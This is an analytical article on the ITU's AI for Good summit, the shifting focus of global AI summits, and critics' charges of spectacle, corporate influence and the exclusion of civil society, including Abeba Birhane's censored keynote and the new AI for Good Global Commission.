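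### Have the summits moved on from safety?

Werner told Cartwright that the AI summits had moved through three phases. He said Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 concentrated on existential risks and guardrails, the meetings in South Korea and France shifted towards innovation and investment, and those in India and Africa were turning to impact. By contrast, he said, AI for Good had focused on practical solutions throughout.

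The summits' names fit his account, since Britain held a "Safety" summit, France an "Action" summit and India an "Impact" summit. The declarations fit it less neatly. The declaration governments signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities". The Seoul Declaration of May 2024 fits worst, because it gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal billing, and 16 AI companies promised at the summit to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. The real break came in Paris in February 2025, where the final statement was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

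Safety then came back in talks between the United States and China. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that after a September summit the United States announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for handling AI incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said AI should stay "always under human control". Neither government has explained what this would require companies to do.

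Werner spoke in February, so he could not have known about these talks. He also called the debate a pendulum, which fits later events better than his three phases do. By late 2026 the two leading AI powers were discussing control with each other, while participants at the larger meetings talked mostly about access and development.

### Smaller clubs and binding rules

This split is roughly what some critics of a large UN role recommended. Responding to a leaked draft from the UN's advisory body on AI, Kerry (2024) argued in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* that smaller networks of governments and experts were already cooperating faster than a UN superstructure could, and that the UN should concentrate on access and capacity-building. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raises doubts about whether the new UN bodies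 could warn of a looming AI catastrophe in nuclear or biological security, or broker the cooperation needed to stop it.

A bolder proposal is to inspect AI laboratories. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues for overseeing AI's producers the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. Neither the United States nor China wants international inspectors in its labs. Nuclear safeguards seemed just as unwelcome in 1953, but the IAEA was operating four years later because the United States and the Soviet Union had each decided that they preferred to see what the other was doing.

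The comparison has a weakness, since a thief can copy an AI model onto a disk and inspectors can't weigh it as they can uranium. Large computing centres are easier to find, though, and few countries have them. According to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. An agreement between these two governments could therefore cover about 90% of that capacity. This is a strong argument for starting with a small group when the aim is to control the most powerful systems, and Werner's appeal to inclusion doesn't answer it.

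The best reply is that people in the other 191 UN member states would live with the consequences of a deal they had no part in making. Smaller groups can also become rival blocs. By August 2026, the American-led Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed up to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that the Chinese group had no Western members and few African ones.

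López gave a more modest answer at the close of the Dialogue, saying that its task was to connect existing efforts, not replace them. That would allow an American-Chinese agreement on dangerous models alongside a UN process on skills, languages and access, the areas where Werner's arguments are strongest.

The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will be harder than the first. López and Tammsaar could write their own summary of what they had heard, but their successors, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance in time for a UN review that September. The resolution does not yet provide for a third Dialogue.

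## What do critics say about AI for Good, and how have Werner and ITU replied?

Critics say that the AI for Good summit is a show that produces more talk than results, that companies decide what counts as "good" there, and that civil society has too little say. Werner has replied to much of this in interviews, though usually in general terms and before the sharpest criticism appeared. ITU answered its best-known critic with a brief statement.

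### Robots at a press conference

On 7 July 2023, nine humanoid robots took questions from journalists in Geneva, with some of their makers beside them. ITU billed it as the world's first press conference of its kind. Five weeks earlier, Werner had told the IoT For All podcast that the press conference was "an experiment" and that he couldn't predict how it would go. He said the summit was there to demonstrate potential and "if it fails, it fails", because success or failure would start a debate about why. Shortly before the event, he told Reuters (2023) that the aim was to show the robots' "capabilities, opportunities and challenges". He also thought robots might take off within five years, as chatbots just had, once better batteries, materials, networks and machine learning came together.

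At a press conference, Sophia, the UN Development Programme's "robot innovation ambassador", claimed that humanoid robots could lead more efficiently than people because they don't have the same biases. A human on the panel pointed out that all of Sophia's data came from humans. According to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023), Sophia then spoke instead of the "effective synergy" of people and AI working together.

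It is unclear how much of this was unscripted. ITU's *Working together for a better AI future* described "spontaneous, unscripted questions and answers". The Associated Press, in Newsday (2023), reported that organisers did not specify how far people had scripted or programmed the answers, and that Sophia sometimes uses lines by a team of writers at Hanson Robotics, its maker. Both accounts could be partly right, since a robot can answer a spontaneous question with a prepared reply.

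At least one answer does look improvised, since a scriptwriter is unlikely to have planned the misunderstanding. A journalist asked a robot when it expected to "hit the mainstream", and it replied, "As for hitting, don't worry, I am a friendly robot." ITU put the exchange at the top of its own article. The Associated Press noted awkward pauses, audio problems and stilted replies. Organisers blamed the delays on the internet connection.

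The moderator did tell reporters that the point was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics, according to the UN's *ITU / Humanoid Robot Presser* (2023). But almost any event would pass Werner's own test, that it should spark discussion. An audience can judge what a robot can do only if it knows which answers a person wrote, and ITU could easily have told them.

Robots have remained a large part of the summit. For 2025, ITU advertised a 20,000-square-metre "AI and Robotics for Good" expo with over 100 live demonstrations. UN News (2025) reported that youth teams from underserved communities would present robots for disaster recovery and waste management. The youth robotics challenge featured again in 2026, and ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026) also promised demonstrations of brain-computer interfaces.

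The 2026 summit also launched an ITU focus group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines). *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the group's leaders are Chinese and that it will next meet in Hangzhou. The group answers the charge of spectacle better than anything Werner said in 2023, because it could work out how to test a care robot before a nursing home buys one.

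### More than a talking shop?

Werner raised this charge himself, telling IoT For All that AI for Good was "more than just a talk shop" and making the same point to Huawei. As evidence, he cites the focus groups, the start-up contest and the machine-learning challenges, which do produce work that lasts beyond the summit.

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, thinks the summit's organisers use the wrong measures of success. In *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), an interview with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, she said they took pride in attendance, sponsorships and the number of apps built. She would rather count "actual improvement of lives on the ground". Werner would find it hard to disagree, since he told Huawei that the SDGs give his team something "implementable and measurable".

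There is little independent evidence either way. Stokel-Walker found one concrete product in the summit's workshop rooms. In March 2025 ITU adopted F.748.44, which supporters call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The supporters are now turning it into a testing system, and a group of partners launched an initiative at the 2026 summit to develop it further. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads the work.

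Arnaud Taddei of the chipmaker Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained at the same summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. His friends in China, he said, "have organized themselves". This suggests that ITU does more than talk, because governments and companies seldom plan so carefully for an organisation that doesn't. But ITU's engineers were writing standards long before the AI summit existed, so F.748.44 is better evidence of ITU's value than of AI for Good's.

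A less encouraging precedent is the Broadband Commission, a group of leaders that ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Munga (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and former adviser to Kenya's government, reviews its record in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* Over 15 years the commission issued more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start Giga, which connects schools to the internet. But it missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online, and only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

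The missed targets show that presidents and chief executives can agree on recommendations for 15 years without the problem going away. They don't prove that the Broadband Commission was useless, because nobody knows how many people would be online if it had never existed.

ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, gave the most candid defence. He said on a panel at the 2026 summit that binding global rules on AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. If he is right, a UN agency can for now offer mostly voluntary standards and discussion. That is a more modest claim than Werner's and easier to defend.

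### Who decides what is good?

Some critics say that "good" has no definition. Werner answers with the SDGs, an agreed definition that he called "a pretty good starting point" on the IoT For All podcast. This is a fair reply to those critics, but it is less useful against people who accept the goals and object to who gets to speak for those goals.

A week before the 2025 summit opened, AI scholars and human rights advocates circulated an open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*. They asked the UN to stop legitimizing the AI industry and argued that companies involved in war crimes could not be trusted to solve crises they had helped to create. Werner does not appear to have replied publicly.

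On 8 July Birhane made a similar argument on the summit's main stage in her keynote, "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is a faith that technology can fix social problems. According to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she sent ITU an abstract more than a month in advance and her slides a week in advance. Two hours before she was due to speak, the organisers told her that the talk needed substantial changes and that she could either turn it into a fireside chat without visuals or cut it.

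They went through the slides one by one. Birhane removed the references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also told Goudarzi that she took out a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to delete it or add hundreds of other logos so that it didn't single out those five companies. They told her to withdraw, but changed their minds about ten minutes later and let her speak with the slide included.

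Most of the detail comes from Birhane, but she has published both the original slides and the cut version, and ITU has not contradicted her. She also gave her account to the local news site Geneva Solutions, as Jefford (2025) reported in *Daily Brief*. ITU told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society, and did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised. Werner does not appear to have commented publicly.

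ITU may have asked for the cuts about Gaza for a reason it preferred not to give. It works by consensus among its member states, including Israel, and might not want a speaker to accuse one of them of genocide from its main stage. That would be a poor excuse for raising the cuts two hours before the talk, and it would not explain the objection to a slide about Meta's data or the request to hide five companies among hundreds. ITU deserves some credit for inviting Birhane when the title of her talk made clear that she would attack the summit's premise, and she told the audience that being on stage was "a good start".

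Her talk also bears on Werner's case for standards. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she described Smart Check, Amsterdam's algorithm for assessing welfare eligibility. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and postcodes, used only 15 criteria and invited outsiders to criticise the design. Amsterdam did much of what a good standard would require and, in her words, "did everything right", but it still had to halt the system.

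A defender of standards could reply that openness probably helped the city see the problem and stop. Birhane concludes instead that some problems are social and that a more careful algorithm will not solve them. The two readings are compatible, because officials may keep using an algorithm even after a test shows it is unfair.

Her best argument accepts Werner's use of the SDGs to define good. She told Goudarzi that SDG 16, the goal on peace and justice, was "way off track", and she accused large technology companies of using their social projects as a shield while supplying cloud services to governments at war. By Werner's definition, a company's military contracts count as well as its flood forecasts, so the summit can't showcase the forecasts and ignore the contracts. Werner seems never to have said how AI for Good should treat a company that helps with one goal and sets back another.

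Birhane wants the UN to end its partnerships with technology companies whose government clients are enabling war crimes. She also wants governments to regulate cloud infrastructure as a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. Ending those partnerships would be expensive for the summit. Microsoft, one of the companies on her slide, was the platinum sponsor and "strategic partner" of the 2019 edition, according to ITU (2019). Werner could also lose some of the engineers and free training he relies on to bring AI to poorer countries. ITU could still publish a rule on which companies it will work with, and apply it to sponsors as well as speakers.

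She also counted 82 speakers on the main stage in 2025, of whom 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society organisations. The other 37 presumably included people from governments and UN agencies. Industry speakers outnumbered those from academia and civil society combined by more than four to one, although Werner says the summit tries to bring "as many different voices to the table as possible". The count covers only the main stage and doesn't measure how critical each speaker was.

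Companies are also involved in some of the outlets that interview Werner. Huawei, an ITU member, published one of his fuller interviews in its own magazine. GZERO Media, which has interviewed him several times, produces a series from global meetings in partnership with Microsoft. An interviewer for a company magazine is unlikely to press him on corporate influence. That doesn't make his answers wrong, and Huawei's interviewer did ask how AI could be good for everyone rather than a select few.

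Birhane eventually gave the full talk at MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

### A commission without civil society

At the start of July 2026, ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of political and business leaders due to meet once a year at the summit. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is the permanent vice-chair, and ITU provides the secretariat. It follows the model of the Broadband Commission. The commission will issue "calls to action" and try to turn them into joint projects on trust, access and the use of AI for global problems, but it cannot make rules.

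Benioff told Axios that the commission's members "build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities" (*UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, 2026). IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists all 44 members. Of these, 28 work for companies, investment funds or the mobile industry's trade association, eight hold office in national governments, and six work for international organisations.

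The other two members come closest to representing civil society. Jesper Brodin chairs The B Team, a non-profit led largely by business figures, and advises the IKEA Foundation. Father Eric Salobir is president of the Human Technology Foundation. No member represents a university or a human rights group. Industry has nearly two-thirds of the seats, a larger share than Birhane found on the main stage the year before.

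The best argument for including so many executives is that companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and the African mobile operator MTN could help pay for the AI infrastructure Africa lacks. Munga writes that Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity and that a proposed $60 billion fund for African AI has yet to take off. Africa also has the largest group of policymakers in the Commission, including Kagame and ministers from Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. In this respect, ITU has given the Global South the real representation Werner asks for.

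But the AI for Good Global Commission's agenda goes well beyond building data centres, and its strategic overview includes the question of how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. The group includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, who know the subject extremely well but also have the most to lose from some of the possible answers. An independent economist or a consumer group would be useful in that discussion.

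In the week of the first meeting, over 45 organisations and experts objected in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They included the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the Committee to Protect Journalists, along with many groups from the Global South, such as KICTANet in Kenya and IT for Change in India. Objections to a body that gives Africa more say therefore came from the Global South as well as from Western campaigners.

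The letter was friendly. The signatories praised ITU for its part in the World Summit on the Information Society, which helped establish the idea that governments and companies should not run the internet by themselves. They also thanked it for helping to include civil society in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But they complained that other AI bodies too often invite them "to comment after priorities have already been established". They asked for independent civil society and academic participation inside the Commission, and for a regular way to contribute expertise to its work. They also wanted ITU to explain how the Commission relates to the Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel, and offered to meet Bogdan-Martin in Geneva that week.

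Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that such groups should be included because they often work with marginalised people and are the quickest to hear from those whom AI has harmed. This is close to Werner's own argument that AI is too important to leave to experts. A minister can also represent a community but, especially if the minister's own department bought a faulty welfare algorithm, may hear about the problem later than these groups do.

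Neither ITU nor Werner appears to have answered the letter publicly. On 8 July ITU quoted Bogdan-Martin as saying that the week in Geneva was about connecting policy discussions to "consultations with civil society", but the signatories say they are already consulted.

The AI for Good Global Commission has made one small change to *About the Commission*. In an early version, ITU described the members as leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". The Commission has since removed "civil society" from that sentence and added that new commissioners "are set to join", bringing a wider range of expertise and perspectives.

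Removing the words made the description more accurate, and the new sentence suggests that ITU may be willing to widen the membership. ITU has not linked either change to the letter or said whether the new commissioners will come from civil society or universities.

On 15 July the digital rights group Access Now held its own one-hour event, *Not AI for Good*, with Birhane among the speakers and Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity and digitalisation on the panel. Giulio Coppi, who works on humanitarian issues at Access Now, told Stokel-Walker that the UN Dialogue had warned of AI's humanitarian risks, while the summit spent the week listening to industry's idea of good.
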